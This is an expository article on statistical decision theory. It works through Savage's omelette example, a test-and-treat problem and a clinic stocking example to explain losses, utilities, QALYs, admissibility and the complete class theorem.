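# Statistical decision theory: choosing among actions when the state of the world is unknown

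## The parts of a decision problem

Statistical decision theory is the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty when data can reduce the uncertainty but seldom remove it. It describes a choice by the available actions, the possible states of the world, the loss from each action in each state, and the data about which state is the true one. The aim is to find a good rule for choosing an action based on the data. Abraham Wald, a mathematician at Columbia University, founded the field with a paper in 1939 and a book in 1950. Doctors, economists and health agencies now use it to choose treatments, to decide how likely an illness must be before treatment is worth its harms and which drugs a health service should pay for, and to plan research. Statisticians also use it to compare their own methods, because estimating a quantity or testing a hypothesis is itself a choice under uncertainty.

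### Actions, states and consequences

An action is an option open to the decision maker. A state of the world, or state, is a full description of the unknown facts on which the consequences of the actions depend. What counts as full depends on the problem. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) required a state to leave no relevant aspect undescribed, so if the only relevant question is whether an egg has gone off, "good" and "rotten" are complete descriptions. A consequence is whatever happens to the decision maker as a result of taking a given action in a given state.

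The egg comes from Savage's own example. Someone has broken five good eggs into a bowl for an omelette. A sixth egg, still whole, may be rotten, and the cook must either use it now or waste it. There are three actions and two states:

| Action | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five good eggs lost |
| Break it into a saucer first | Six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
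| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg lost | Five-egg omelette |

The cook chooses the row, and the state of the egg determines the column. In the theory, an action is just its row of consequences, so two actions with the same consequence in every state count as the same action.

Savage considered two ways in which this table might be too simple for real decisions. First, the cook may not know whether one rotten egg ruins a six-egg omelette. The table then needs more columns, giving four states, one for each combination of the egg's condition and the answer to that question. Second, the cook may face another choice later, such as what to eat if the omelette fails. The table then needs more rows, such as "break it into the bowl, and have toast if that goes wrong". A whole plan, including its contingencies, thus counts as one action, which the decision maker picks at the start.

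Carried to its limit, the approach would have people choose a policy for the rest of their lives all at once. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" and thought people could not do this even for a picnic or a game of chess. In practice, people pick out a small problem and treat it as if it were the whole world. Savage could offer no general criteria for picking out the problem and thought it might be a matter of judgement and experience. This gap matters because an option or a possibility that the analyst leaves out of the table cannot affect the answer, however good the mathematics.

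The calculations also need a number in each cell, because consequences such as omelettes can't be averaged. A loss is a number for how bad an action is in a given state, with higher numbers worse. The same information can be expressed as a utility, a number for how good a consequence is, with higher numbers better. In his book, Savage used "loss" to mean how much worse an action is than the best action in the same state, which other writers call "regret".

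### Data and decision rules

Breaking the egg into a saucer lets the decision maker inspect it before deciding, but leaves a saucer to wash. Most of the theory's interest lies in less reliable observations. To use them, the decision maker needs a data model, which gives the probability of each possible result in each state. *Statistical decision problems* (Hoff, 2013) defines a statistical decision problem as a data-generating process, a set of probability models (one for each state), and a loss for every pair of state and decision.

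A decision rule assigns an action to every possible set of data. The decision maker can write rules down before seeing any data, and so can compare them in advance.

Kempthorne (2016), in *Decision Theoretic Framework*, gives an example in which the owner of some drilling rights can drill, sell the rights, or sell part of them. The site either has oil or does not. A study of the rock formation gives a reading of 0 or 1, and a reading of 1 has probability 0.7 if there is oil and 0.4 if there is none. A rule assigns one of the three actions to each reading, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 rules. In general, the number of rules is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of possible results, which grows quickly. Three actions and ten possible results give 59,049 rules.

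Three of the nine oil rules ignore the reading. Another perversely has the owner sell after a reading that favours oil and drill after one that does not. It is included because the list contains every possible plan, and a sound criterion for choosing among plans should eliminate unreasonable ones without relying on common sense.

The standard tasks of statistics are also decision problems. In a hypothesis test, the two actions are to accept the hypothesis or to reject it. The loss is zero for a correct decision and positive for a wrong one, and the two possible errors can have different losses. In estimation, the action is the number the statistician reports, and a common loss is the squared distance between that number and the true value.

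### Probability, expected value and Bayes' theorem

A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how likely something is, and the probabilities of a complete set of mutually exclusive possibilities add up to 1. Almost everyone agrees on this arithmetic, but there is disagreement about what probability means. Savage sorted the views into three groups. On objectivistic views, probability describes the behaviour of repeatable events such as coin tosses. On personalistic views, it measures one person's confidence that a statement is true, and two reasonable people with the same evidence may differ. On necessary views, it measures how strongly one set of statements logically supports another.

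The choice of view has practical effects. The error rate of a medical test is a long-run frequency, so an objectivist accepts it as a probability. But a particular patient either is ill or is not, so a strict objectivist must hold that the probability of illness in that patient is either 0 or 1, or meaningless.

The expected value of an uncertain quantity is the average of its possible values, with each value weighted by its probability. In Kempthorne's example drilling has a loss of 0 if there is oil and 12 if there is none. If the probability of oil is 0.2, the expected loss from drilling is

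0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 12 = 9.6.

The average loss would approach 9.6 over a long series of wells with the same odds, though no single well produces that loss.

Bayes' theorem converts the probability of the data in each state into the probability of each state given the data. With a vertical bar for "given", it reads

P(state | data) = P(data | state) × P(state) / P(data),

where P(data) is the sum of the products P(data | state) × P(state) over all the states. The probability of a state before the data, P(state), is the prior; the probability after the data, P(state | data), is the posterior. Suppose again that the prior probability of oil is 0.2, and that the rock reading comes out as 1. The product for oil is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and the product for no oil is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The posterior probability of oil is therefore 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.32), or about 0.30. The reading favours oil, but only enough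 to move the probability from 20% to 30%. No one disputes this arithmetic. Statisticians do dispute whether there is always a prior to put into it.

### The test-and-treat example

A patient may have a certain illness. A doctor has a test that can err, and must decide whether to treat. The states are "ill" and "healthy", the actions are "treat" and "do not treat", and the losses are as follows:

| Action | Patient is ill | Patient is healthy |
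|---|---|---|
| Treat | 2 | 1 |
| Do not treat | 10 | 0 |

The numbers are invented, but each has a plausible explanation. A healthy person loses nothing without treatment and 1 with it, because of the side effects. Untreated illness has a loss of 10. Treating it is the right action but still has a loss of 2, because the treatment has side effects and does not undo all the harm of the disease.

The data model for the test has one row for each state:

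| State | Positive result | Negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Healthy | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Each row adds up to 1. The 0.9 is the chance that an ill patient gets a positive result, not the chance that a patient with a positive result is ill. Calculating the second from the first requires Bayes' theorem and a prior, and the example so far does not include how common the illness is among patients like this one.

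With two actions and two possible results there are 2 × 2 = 4 decision rules:

| Rule | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Never treat | Do not treat | Do not treat |
| Always treat | Treat | Treat |
| Treat if positive | Treat | Do not treat |
| Treat if negative | Do not treat | Treat |

We assume for now that the test is free and harmless. "Treat if negative" corresponds to the perverse oil rule. The test misses one ill patient in ten, and a missed illness is by far the worst outcome in the table, so it is hard to tell by inspection whether a doctor should follow the more natural rule, "treat if positive", or treat everyone.

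### From Wald to Savage

By 1938 statisticians had separate bodies of theory on how best to estimate an unknown quantity and how best to test a hypothesis. According to the International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences' *Abraham Wald* (2008), others must have noticed that both were kinds of decision under uncertainty, but Wald was the first to treat them formally that way. He came to statistics late. He was born in 1902 in what is now Cluj, Romania, trained as a geometer in Vienna, worked there on economic statistics, and left for the United States in 1938, the year Nazi Germany annexed Austria.

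Wald's 1939 paper treated estimation and testing as two cases of one general problem. Schneeweiss (2005) observed in *Abraham Wald* that the paper already contained all the main concepts of the later theory, though not always under their present names. Wald called the loss a "weight function" because it gave the relative importance of the possible errors. He emphasised that neither mathematics nor statistics could determine its shape, a point Giocoli (2011) highlighted in *From Wald to Savage*.

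During the war, Wald worked on quality control for military supplies, which led him to develop tests that let the inspector stop as soon as the evidence is clear enough. Giocoli credited Wald's 1947 paper with the first truly general formulation of the decision problem. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1949) weakened the theory's assumptions so that it covered most of the problems in the statistical literature. His earlier conditions had excluded even some very simple losses, such as 0 for a correct decision and 1 for a wrong one. He published a book with the same title in 1950.

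In 1946 the economist Jacob Marschak reviewed *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the book in which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern founded game theory, and remarked that their economic man had to be a statistical man as well. In a footnote, which Giocoli quotes, he added that for Wald "being a statistical man implies being an economic man". Marschak had seen early that Wald's approach was new in requiring the statistician to consider how much loss each mistake would cause, much as a firm or a shopper does.

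Some statisticians objected to specifying losses. Ronald Fisher, the most prominent of them, argued in 1955 that scientific inference assigns no losses to faulty judgements and does not assume that anyone could work them out. Savage had already argued that asserting something is also an act, and that its consequences should not be ignored just because they are hard to trace. He also thought that many apparent questions about what to assert are really practical ones, such as which kind of razor to issue to an army. Fisher's objection keeps some force in pure science, where it is hard to say how much harm a slightly wrong value for the speed of light would do. It is much weaker in medicine, because the doctor in the example has to do something, and a missed illness is just as harmful if no one puts a number on it.

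Leonard Savage, who had worked in the same wartime research group as Wald, wrote *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951) as an informal exposition of Wald's book, at the request of the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*. He replaced much of the technical vocabulary with the plain words "acts", "consequences" and "states", and his opening example was whether to carry an umbrella. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he went further and argued that anyone whose preferences are consistent in certain ways acts as if they had a probability for every state and a utility for every consequence. Wald, by contrast, had used priors as a mathematical device and said explicitly that he was not assuming they existed.

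### Three separate questions

Wald and Savage laid out decision problems in the same way but disagreed about what to do next. Separating three questions makes their disagreement, and most later ones in the field, easier to follow.

Someone has to value the consequences, for example by assigning a loss of 10 to an untreated illness. The patient might choose a different figure from the doctor or the health service that pays for treatment. Wald treated the losses as given, though he admitted that they are often hard to measure.

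A decision problem also needs a way to express uncertainty about the state. Good clinic records might justify a single probability that a patient is ill. A few conflicting studies might justify only a range, perhaps from 5% to 30%, and sometimes a doctor can justify saying only that illness is "unlikely".

The last part is the criterion for choosing a rule. If the doctor has a prior, they can pick the rule with the lowest expected loss. If not, they might guard against the worst case, which Wald called a reasonable solution when no prior is available, though he never defended it very strongly. The worst case can mean either the largest loss or the largest regret, and the two can lead to different rules.

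Two doctors who disagree about whether to treat may differ over any of these. Better records could settle a disagreement about how common the illness is. But the doctors could agree on every recorded fact and still make different choices because they differ over how bad the side effects are or how much weight to give the worst case.

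## How consequences are turned into utilities and losses

In the test-and-treat example, the loss is 0 for a healthy, untreated patient, 1 for a healthy patient who suffers needless side effects, 2 for an ill patient who is treated, and 10 for an ill patient who is not. Most doctors would accept this order, but the sizes of the losses are harder to justify, and the decision depends on them. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of being ill and the doctor has no test. Treating has an expected loss of 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, and not treating has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2, so the doctor should treat. If untreated illness had a loss of 3 instead of 10, the order of the outcomes would be the same, but not treating would have an expected loss of only 0.6, so the doctor should not treat.

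Ranking the outcomes is enough when each action has a known outcome, because the decision maker can choose the action with the best one. Under uncertainty, an action can lead to better or worse outcomes, and the choice depends on how much better some outcomes are than others.

### Measuring preferences with gambles

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, used chance to measure these distances. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), someone choosing a holiday destination likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. They can have Bangkok for certain or enter a lottery that sends winners to Cardiff and losers to Amsterdam. If the two options seem equally good to them when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff, so it has utility 0.75 on a scale where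 Amsterdam has 0 and Cardiff has 1.

The 0 and the 1 are arbitrary. If we put Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would be at 4, and every choice between lotteries would stay the same. Celsius and Fahrenheit similarly have different zeros and degree sizes, but the larger of two temperature differences is the larger on both scales. We can therefore say that one improvement is twice as large as another, but not that one outcome is "twice as good" as another.

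The method also gives a meaning to the losses in the test-and-treat example. If being healthy and untreated has a utility of 1 and being ill and untreated has a utility of 0, each outcome's utility is 1 minus a tenth of its loss. Needless treatment has a loss of 1, so its utility is 0.9. The patient therefore considers it exactly as bad as a 10% chance of being ill and untreated and a 90% chance of being healthy and untreated. For a patient who would accept at most a 2% chance of untreated illness to avoid the side effects, the loss should be 0.2.

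Utilities measured in this way cannot be compared between people. Two travellers may give identical answers about every lottery even if one would love to go to Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it less than the other destinations. A health service that adds up benefits across patients therefore needs a further assumption about how one person's gain compares with another's.

### The expected utility theorem

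The holiday example assumes that a lottery is worth the average utility of its prizes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived this from four conditions, or axioms, on a person's preferences between lotteries with known chances. Write A ≽ B for "A is at least as good as B", and pA + (1 − p)B for a lottery that gives A with probability p and B otherwise. The axioms are:

- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
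- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then for some probability p the lottery pA + (1 − p)C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for every C and every p above 0.

By the expected utility theorem, anyone whose preferences satisfy all four axioms chooses as if they assigned each outcome a utility and picked the lottery with the highest expected utility. These utilities are unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

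A lottery with equal chances of a holiday in Bangkok or Cardiff shows the main idea of the proof. By continuity, Bangkok is as good as some gamble between the best outcome, Cardiff, and the worst, Amsterdam. In this example, the gamble has a 0.75 chance of Cardiff. By independence, replacing Bangkok with that gamble makes the lottery neither better nor worse. The chance of Cardiff is then 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.875, and the rest is the chance of Amsterdam. This 0.875 is also the expected utility of the original lottery. Every lottery can be reduced in this way to a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and a higher chance of the best is better.

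Philosophers have questioned each axiom. It is not obvious that a reasonable person must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Many decision theorists therefore require only that a person could fill the gaps in their preferences without violating the other axioms. The usual defence of transitivity is the "money pump" argument. Someone who finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, but strictly prefers A to C, should be willing to swap A for B, then B for C, and then pay a little to get A back. They end up with A again but less money. Continuity rules out any outcome so terrible that no chance of it, however small, is acceptable. Some people say death is such an outcome, but most of them accept a small risk of it when they cross a road to buy a newspaper.

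### The Allais choices

Independence is the most disputed axiom. In the early 1950s, the French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in which many people violate it. Savage gave a version in dollars. In the first choice, option A is $500,000 for certain, and option B is a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, option C is an 11% chance of $500,000 and otherwise nothing, and option D is a 10% chance of $2,500,000 and otherwise nothing.

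Many people choose A over B, because they would hate to miss a certain fortune, and D over C, because 10% and 11% seem almost the same and the larger prize is five times as big. No set of utilities allows both choices. Let u(0), u(0.5) and u(2.5) be the utilities of the three prizes, in millions of dollars. Preferring A to B means that

u(0.5) > 0.10 u(2.5) + 0.89 u(0.5) + 0.01 u(0),

and subtracting 0.89 u(0.5) from both sides leaves 0.11 u(0.5) > 0.10 u(2.5) + 0.01 u(0). Preferring D to C means that

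0.10 u(2.5) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(0.5) + 0.89 u(0),

and subtracting 0.89 u(0) from both sides leaves exactly the opposite inequality. Caution about money does not explain the pattern. A very cautious person can satisfy the axioms by choosing A and C, and a bold one by choosing B and D.

Savage admitted that he had made the common choices himself. He then imagined the options as a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

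| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| B | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| D | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

In each choice, the last column is the same for both options, so it should not matter. Without it, the two choices are identical. Savage concluded that he had made a mistake and switched from D to C, although he still felt drawn to D.

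Others have replied that the table leaves out how a person feels about the outcome. Someone who chooses B and draws ticket 1 wins nothing after passing up a certain fortune, which may feel much worse than winning nothing after choosing D. If these are different consequences, the common choices are consistent with the axiom. This reply is plausible, but it needs a limit on what counts as part of a consequence, because otherwise no choices could violate independence.

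A more radical response is to keep the common choices and drop the axiom. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a theory in which a reasonable person may give the worst outcomes of a gamble more weight than their probabilities, so that certainty has a value of its own. Anyone who finds Savage's table persuasive on reflection has a strong argument against this theory. Even if Savage was right about how people should choose, the Allais pattern makes utilities harder to measure, because people answer questions about gambles with their first reactions.

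### Two ways to put a number on health

The standard gamble applies the lottery method to health. Casali, Licitra and colleagues (2026), in *Medical decision analysis for personalized oncology at the patient bedside*, describe a cancer patient whose treatment would bring a cure but leave lasting damage. The doctor asks what risk of death the patient would accept for a cure without the damage. If the patient would accept a risk of at most 10%, a cure with the damage has a utility of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1. People who give certainty extra weight will accept only tiny risks of death, so their answers will make the damage look milder than it is to them.

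The time trade-off avoids gambles. The interviewer asks how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in the impaired state. Someone who answers seven would give up three of the ten years for full health, so the state has a value of 7/10 = 0.7.

For states that seem worse than death, the interviewer has to change the question. In the version now in common use, the person imagines ten years in full health followed by ten years in the bad state, and compares this with a shorter life in full health. If six healthy years would be just as good, the bad state's value u satisfies 10 + 10u = 6, so u = −0.4.

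### From questionnaires to QALYs

Few clinical trials could conduct such interviews with every patient. Patients usually fill in a short questionnaire instead, and researchers attach values to the answers afterwards. The best-known questionnaire, the EQ-5D, covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In the newer version, the EQ-5D-5L, each of these five dimensions has five levels, from no problems to extreme problems, which makes 5⁵ = 3,125 possible health states.

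A value set converts each health state into a utility. It starts at 1 for full health and subtracts an amount for each problem, as ISPOR's *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?* (2026) explains. If, say, slight problems with usual activities took off 0.05 and moderate pain took off 0.10, a patient with both would have a utility of 0.85. Four years in that state would be 4 × 0.85 = 3.4 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A treatment's benefit is the number of QALYs with it minus the number without it.

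The utilities for health states come from the public. For *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026), Rowen, Mukuria, Bray and colleagues interviewed 1,200 UK adults in 2023, mostly by video call, and each adult valued ten states by time trade-off. The interviews covered 102 states, and the researchers used a statistical model to estimate values for the rest. The worst state was valued at −0.567.

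The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund, was slow to adopt such a set. Researchers published one for England in 2018, but NICE rejected it after reviewers raised concerns about the data and the modelling. For years afterwards, analysts had to convert answers to the five-level questionnaire into values for the older three-level version, the EQ-5D-3L, which were based on interviews in the 1990s. *EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026) reports that NICE has required the new UK value set in its standard analyses for adults since 27 August 2026. The rule is in an interim statement that overrides the existing manuals.

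The change has large effects even for the same treatments and patients. Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026) recalculated 39 past NICE decisions in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*. The QALY gain rose by an average of 12.5% in the 17 decisions about cancer treatments. It fell by an average of 37.5% in the 11 decisions about non-cancer treatments that improved quality of life without extending life.

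In the new set of values, most health states have higher values, and the values are closer together. Suppose a treatment moves patients from a state worth 0.5 to one worth 0.7, and the new values for these states are 0.7 and 0.82. An extra year of life in the worse state now counts as 0.7 QALYs, up from 0.5. Spending a year in the better state rather than the worse one now adds 0.12 QALYs, down from 0.2.

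NICE acknowledged during its consultation that some people with chronic and disabling conditions could lose out, but regarded the new values as a more accurate picture of what the public cares about. Lamb (2026), in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, wrote for the drug companies' trade association that a study of 71 appraisals had also found effects that varied by type of disease. Lamb warned that patients could lose access to some medicines. The companies have an interest here, but the direction of the effect is not in dispute. How many decisions will change is less clear, because NICE has only just begun to use the new values.

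### What adding up QALYs assumes

Multiplying years by quality greatly simplifies how people value their lives. It assumes that a person would give up the same fraction of their remaining time to avoid a condition, however much time remains. Someone who would give up three years in ten would also give up six in twenty, or about four months in one year. But a person might well refuse to give up any time when little is left, or find a condition bearable for a month and intolerable for a decade.

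It also assumes risk neutrality over life years. For someone in full health, ten more years for certain must be exactly as good as an even chance of two years or eighteen. QALYs do not capture the utility of anyone who prefers the certain ten years. Suppose a person's utility for t years in full health is √t, and the person is indifferent between seven healthy years and ten in some impaired state. The time trade-off gives the state a value of 0.7. In a standard gamble between ten healthy years and immediate death, however, the probability of the healthy years would have to be √7/√10, or about 0.84, for the same person to find the gamble as good as ten years in the impaired state. The two methods give different values even though the person's preferences are consistent.

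Casali and colleagues think that average QALYs are useful for populations but don't help an individual patient much, because the patient wants to know the chance of a cure rather than an average over cures and deaths. This objection is fair for individual treatment decisions but weaker when a health service is choosing for thousands of people, because most of the luck averages out. But the service has to assume that a QALY is worth the same to everyone, and Cheng and colleagues note that recent critics have asked whether interviews about people's own preferences can support comparisons between people.

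People also disagree about whose valuations should count. Patients know what their condition is like, while members of the public have to imagine it and may think mainly about the shock of becoming ill. Patients often adapt, and tend to rate their own health higher than the public would. The case for using the public's valuations is that the public pays for the health service, and anyone may one day need any of its treatments. Adaptation may also hide a real loss if people have stopped hoping to walk or work.

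Using patients' values would not always help patients. If the public values a condition at 0.6 and patients value it at 0.8, the patients' figure makes an extra year of life with the condition worth more, but it halves the benefit of a cure, from 0.4 to 0.2 QALYs a year. When the decision is about one person's treatment, that person's own values seem the natural choice. The case for the public's values is better for shared budgets, though it still matters what people are asked. OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* points out that the interviews ask people about their own health, not about how to share resources. When researchers ask how to share resources for care at the end of life, many people put better quality of life ahead of longer life, while the new value set tends to favour treatments that extend life.

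### Losses when the action is a number

When the action is a number, as in estimation or forecasting, the best guess depends on the loss as well as on the probabilities. Consider a clinic that stocks a drug that expires at the end of each week. Its forecast of the number of doses needed next week is:

| Doses needed | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

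Squared loss is the square of the error. For a guess a, the expected loss is the variance of the forecast, which measures its spread, plus (mean − a)². The guess does not affect the variance, and the second term is zero when a is the mean, so the best guess is the mean, 6.

Under absolute loss, the loss is the size of the error, so a miss of eight doses is twice as bad as a miss of four. Raising the guess slightly increases the error if the true number is at or below the guess and reduces it by the same amount if the true number is above. Raising the guess therefore lowers the expected loss until the chance that the true number is at or below it reaches one half, so the best guess is the median, 4.

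Both losses treat too high and too low alike, but the clinic has reason not to. Suppose that an unused dose has a loss of 1 and a missing dose has a loss of 4, because the clinic has to send a patient elsewhere. Let F be the probability that the current stock will be enough. One more dose saves 4 with probability 1 − F and wastes 1 with probability F, so the clinic should keep adding doses as long as

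4(1 − F) > F, or F < 0.8.

The clinic should stock the 80th percentile of weekly demand, the smallest number of doses that will be enough in at least 80% of weeks. Six doses would be enough in only 75% of weeks and ten in 90%, so it should stock ten. The expected loss is 9 with six doses, 8 with ten and 12 with eighteen. In general, if each missing unit causes a loss of s and each spare unit a loss of c, the best stock is the s/(s + c) quantile of demand, which is the median when s and c are equal.

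Squared loss is popular largely because it makes the mathematics easy. It makes an error of ten units a hundred times as bad as an error of one, so rare large errors can dominate the expected loss. Squared loss may suit some problems, but it is a poor fit for catching a flight, because it treats being one minute late as no worse than being one minute early.

As Wald pointed out, mathematics and statistics cannot determine the loss, though he thought money could often measure how much an error mattered. Giocoli traces the idea of a loss function further back, to William Gosset, the Guinness brewer who published as "Student". A brewery can work out the cost of a bad batch from its accounts, but the clinic has no similar record of how bad it is to turn a patient away. Given the same forecast, a manager who thinks a missing dose is no worse than a wasted one should stock four doses, and a manager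 who thinks it is nineteen times as bad should stock eighteen.

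## Judging a decision rule by its expected loss in each state

With the losses settled, we can work out how well each of the four rules in the test-and-treat example would do. Because the test can err, a doctor who follows "treat if positive" will usually treat an ill patient but will sometimes miss the illness. The risk of a rule in a given state is its expected loss there, averaged over the data that the state could produce. For a rule d and a state s,

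R(s, d) = Σ P(x | s) × L(d(x), s),

where the sum runs over the possible results x, d(x) is the action that the rule assigns to x, and L is the loss.

An ill patient tests positive with probability 0.9. Under "treat if positive", the loss is 2 after a positive result and 10 after a negative one, so the risk is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8. For a healthy patient the loss is 1 after a false positive and 0 otherwise, so the risk is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2. The same sums give the rest of the table:

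| Rule | Risk if ill | Risk if healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Never treat | 10 | 0 |
| Always treat | 2 | 1 |
| Treat if positive | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Treat if negative | 9.2 | 0.8 |

None of these numbers depends on how common the illness is, so even someone who thinks it is meaningless to give a particular patient a probability of being ill can accept the whole table.

### Dominance and admissibility

"Treat if negative" has a higher risk than "treat if positive" in both states, so a doctor who accepts the losses has no reason to use it. One rule dominates another if its risk is at least as low in every state and lower in at least one. A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it. In *Bayes with No Shame*, Polson and Zantedeschi (2026) call admissible rules "no-shame" rules, because a dominated rule is worse by the analyst's own loss function.

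Dominance cannot rank the other three rules. Compared with "never treat", "treat if positive" lowers the expected loss by 7.2 if the patient is ill and raises it by 0.2 if the patient is healthy. "Always treat" lowers it by a further 0.8 if the patient is ill and raises it by a further 0.8 if the patient is healthy. Most doctors would accept an increase of 0.2 in one state for a reduction of 7.2 in the other, but dominance alone does not justify this choice, because "never treat" is still the better rule for a healthy patient. To choose among these rules, the doctor needs some way to weigh the states against each other.

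Whether a rule is admissible also depends on the loss. Suppose a surgeon has seen S successes in n operations and must state a probability that the next one will succeed. The natural forecast, S/n, is admissible under squared loss but not under logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. After three successes in three operations, the forecast is 1, so the loss is infinite if the next operation fails. This sequence is possible whenever the true success rate lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the risk is infinite in all those states. Polson and Zantedeschi point out that the forecast (S + ½)/(n + 1) dominates S/n. This forecast is 0.875 after three successes in three operations, and its risk is always finite.

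### The set of risk points

With two states, we can plot each rule as a point on a graph, with its risk for an ill patient on the horizontal axis and for a healthy patient on the vertical. Good rules lie towards the bottom left. The four rules in the example form the corners of a long, thin parallelogram, with "treat if positive" at the bottom left corner.

A doctor can also use a randomised rule. Tossing a fair coin to decide between "never treat" and "treat if positive" gives a risk of (10 + 2.8)/2 = 6.4 if the patient is ill and (0 + 0.2)/2 = 0.1 if not, the point halfway between those two rules. Other odds give the other points on the line between them, and mixtures of all four rules give every point of the parallelogram. The set of all these points, called the risk set, is convex, which means that it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

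The admissible rules lie on the lower left edge, which here consists of two line segments, one from "treat if positive" to "never treat" and the other from "treat if positive" to "always treat". Tossing a coin to choose between "never treat" and "always treat" has risks of 6 and 0.5. This mixture lies inside the parallelogram, and "treat if positive" dominates it, so a mixture of two admissible rules can be inadmissible.

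Few patients would want their treatment chosen at random. Randomised rules matter here mainly because they make the risk set convex, which the next result requires.

### The complete class theorem

If there are finitely many states and all the risks are finite, every admissible rule is a Bayes decision for some prior. This is the simplest of the complete class theorems, which began with Wald. A class of rules is complete if every rule outside it is dominated by a rule inside it, so a decision maker loses nothing by ignoring the rules outside.

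To see why it holds, let p be the prior probability of illness. The expected loss of a rule is then

p × (risk if ill) + (1 − p) × (risk if healthy).

All the points with the same expected loss lie on a straight line with slope −p/(1 − p). Lines nearer the bottom left have lower expected losses. For a known p, the Bayes decision is the last point of the risk set that the line touches as it slides towards the bottom left.

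The proof runs the other way, from the rule to the prior:

1. Take any admissible rule and mark its risk point. Shade the region of points that are lower than it in both states. No rule has a point in this region, because that rule would dominate the one we started with.
2. The shaded region and the risk set are both convex, and they do not overlap. A standard theorem of geometry guarantees that some straight line separates them. The line must pass through the marked point, which belongs to the risk set and is also the corner of the shaded region.
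3. The line cannot slope upwards, because it would then cut through the shaded region. Its equation therefore gives each of the two risks a weight of zero or more. Divide the weights by their sum, and they add up to 1, as prior probabilities must.
4. The whole risk set lies on or above the line, so no rule has a lower expected loss under this prior than the one we started with.

With more than two states, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent replaces the line, and the argument is the same.

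In the example, many lines touch the risk set at "treat if positive". Their slopes range from −0.2/7.2 = −1/36, for the line along the edge to "never treat", to −0.8/0.8 = −1, for the line along the edge to "always treat". "Treat if positive" is therefore a Bayes decision for any probability of illness between 1/37, or about 2.7%, and 1/2. "Never treat" is a Bayes decision below this range and "always treat" above it.

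The converse of the theorem is almost true. If a prior gives every state a positive probability, a Bayes decision for it must be admissible, because a rule that dominated it would have a lower expected loss. If the prior gives some state zero probability, a Bayes decision can be dominated. Suppose the test never gave a false positive. "Treat if positive" would then have risks of 2.8 and 0, and would dominate "never treat", with risks of 10 and 0. But a doctor who was certain that the patient was healthy would expect the same loss from both rules, so "never treat" would still be a Bayes decision.

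*On Experiments* (2025) describes picking an admissible rule as equivalent to picking a prior. The example shows that this is a little too strong, because a range of priors can lead to the same rule and some priors allow an inadmissible rule.

### Problems with infinitely many states

Suppose a laboratory measures the level of some substance in a patient's blood. The measurement X follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with variance 1 around the true level μ. The state is μ, which could be any number, and the loss is the squared error. Kasy (2017), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, works out the risk of any estimate of the form α + βX:

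β² + (α + (β − 1)μ)².

The β² term comes from the randomness of the measurement, and the rest is the square of the bias, which is the amount by which the estimate is off on average. Reporting X has a risk of 1 for every μ. Reporting X/2 has a risk of (1 + μ²)/4, which is lower if μ is between about −1.7 and 1.7 and higher outside that range.

Reporting X is admissible, but it is not a Bayes decision for any prior. If the prior for μ is a normal distribution around 0 with variance K, the best estimate is X × K/(K + 1), which is closer to 0 than X is. A wider prior moves the estimate closer to X. Giving equal weight to every possible μ would make the estimate exactly X, but those weights add up to infinity, so they are not probabilities. Statisticians call this weighting an improper prior.

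Theorems for infinite problems therefore need either extra conditions or a broader idea of a Bayes decision. Kasy's version requires the risks to vary continuously with the state and the set of states to be compact, which for a single number means a bounded range that includes its endpoints. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) surveys results that replace this restriction with other technical conditions. In these results, every admissible rule is either a limit of Bayes decisions or a Bayes decision for an improper prior. Some problems have no admissible rule. In one of the paper's examples, the action is any number above 0 and up to 1, and the loss is the number itself, so half of any chosen number would always be a better choice.

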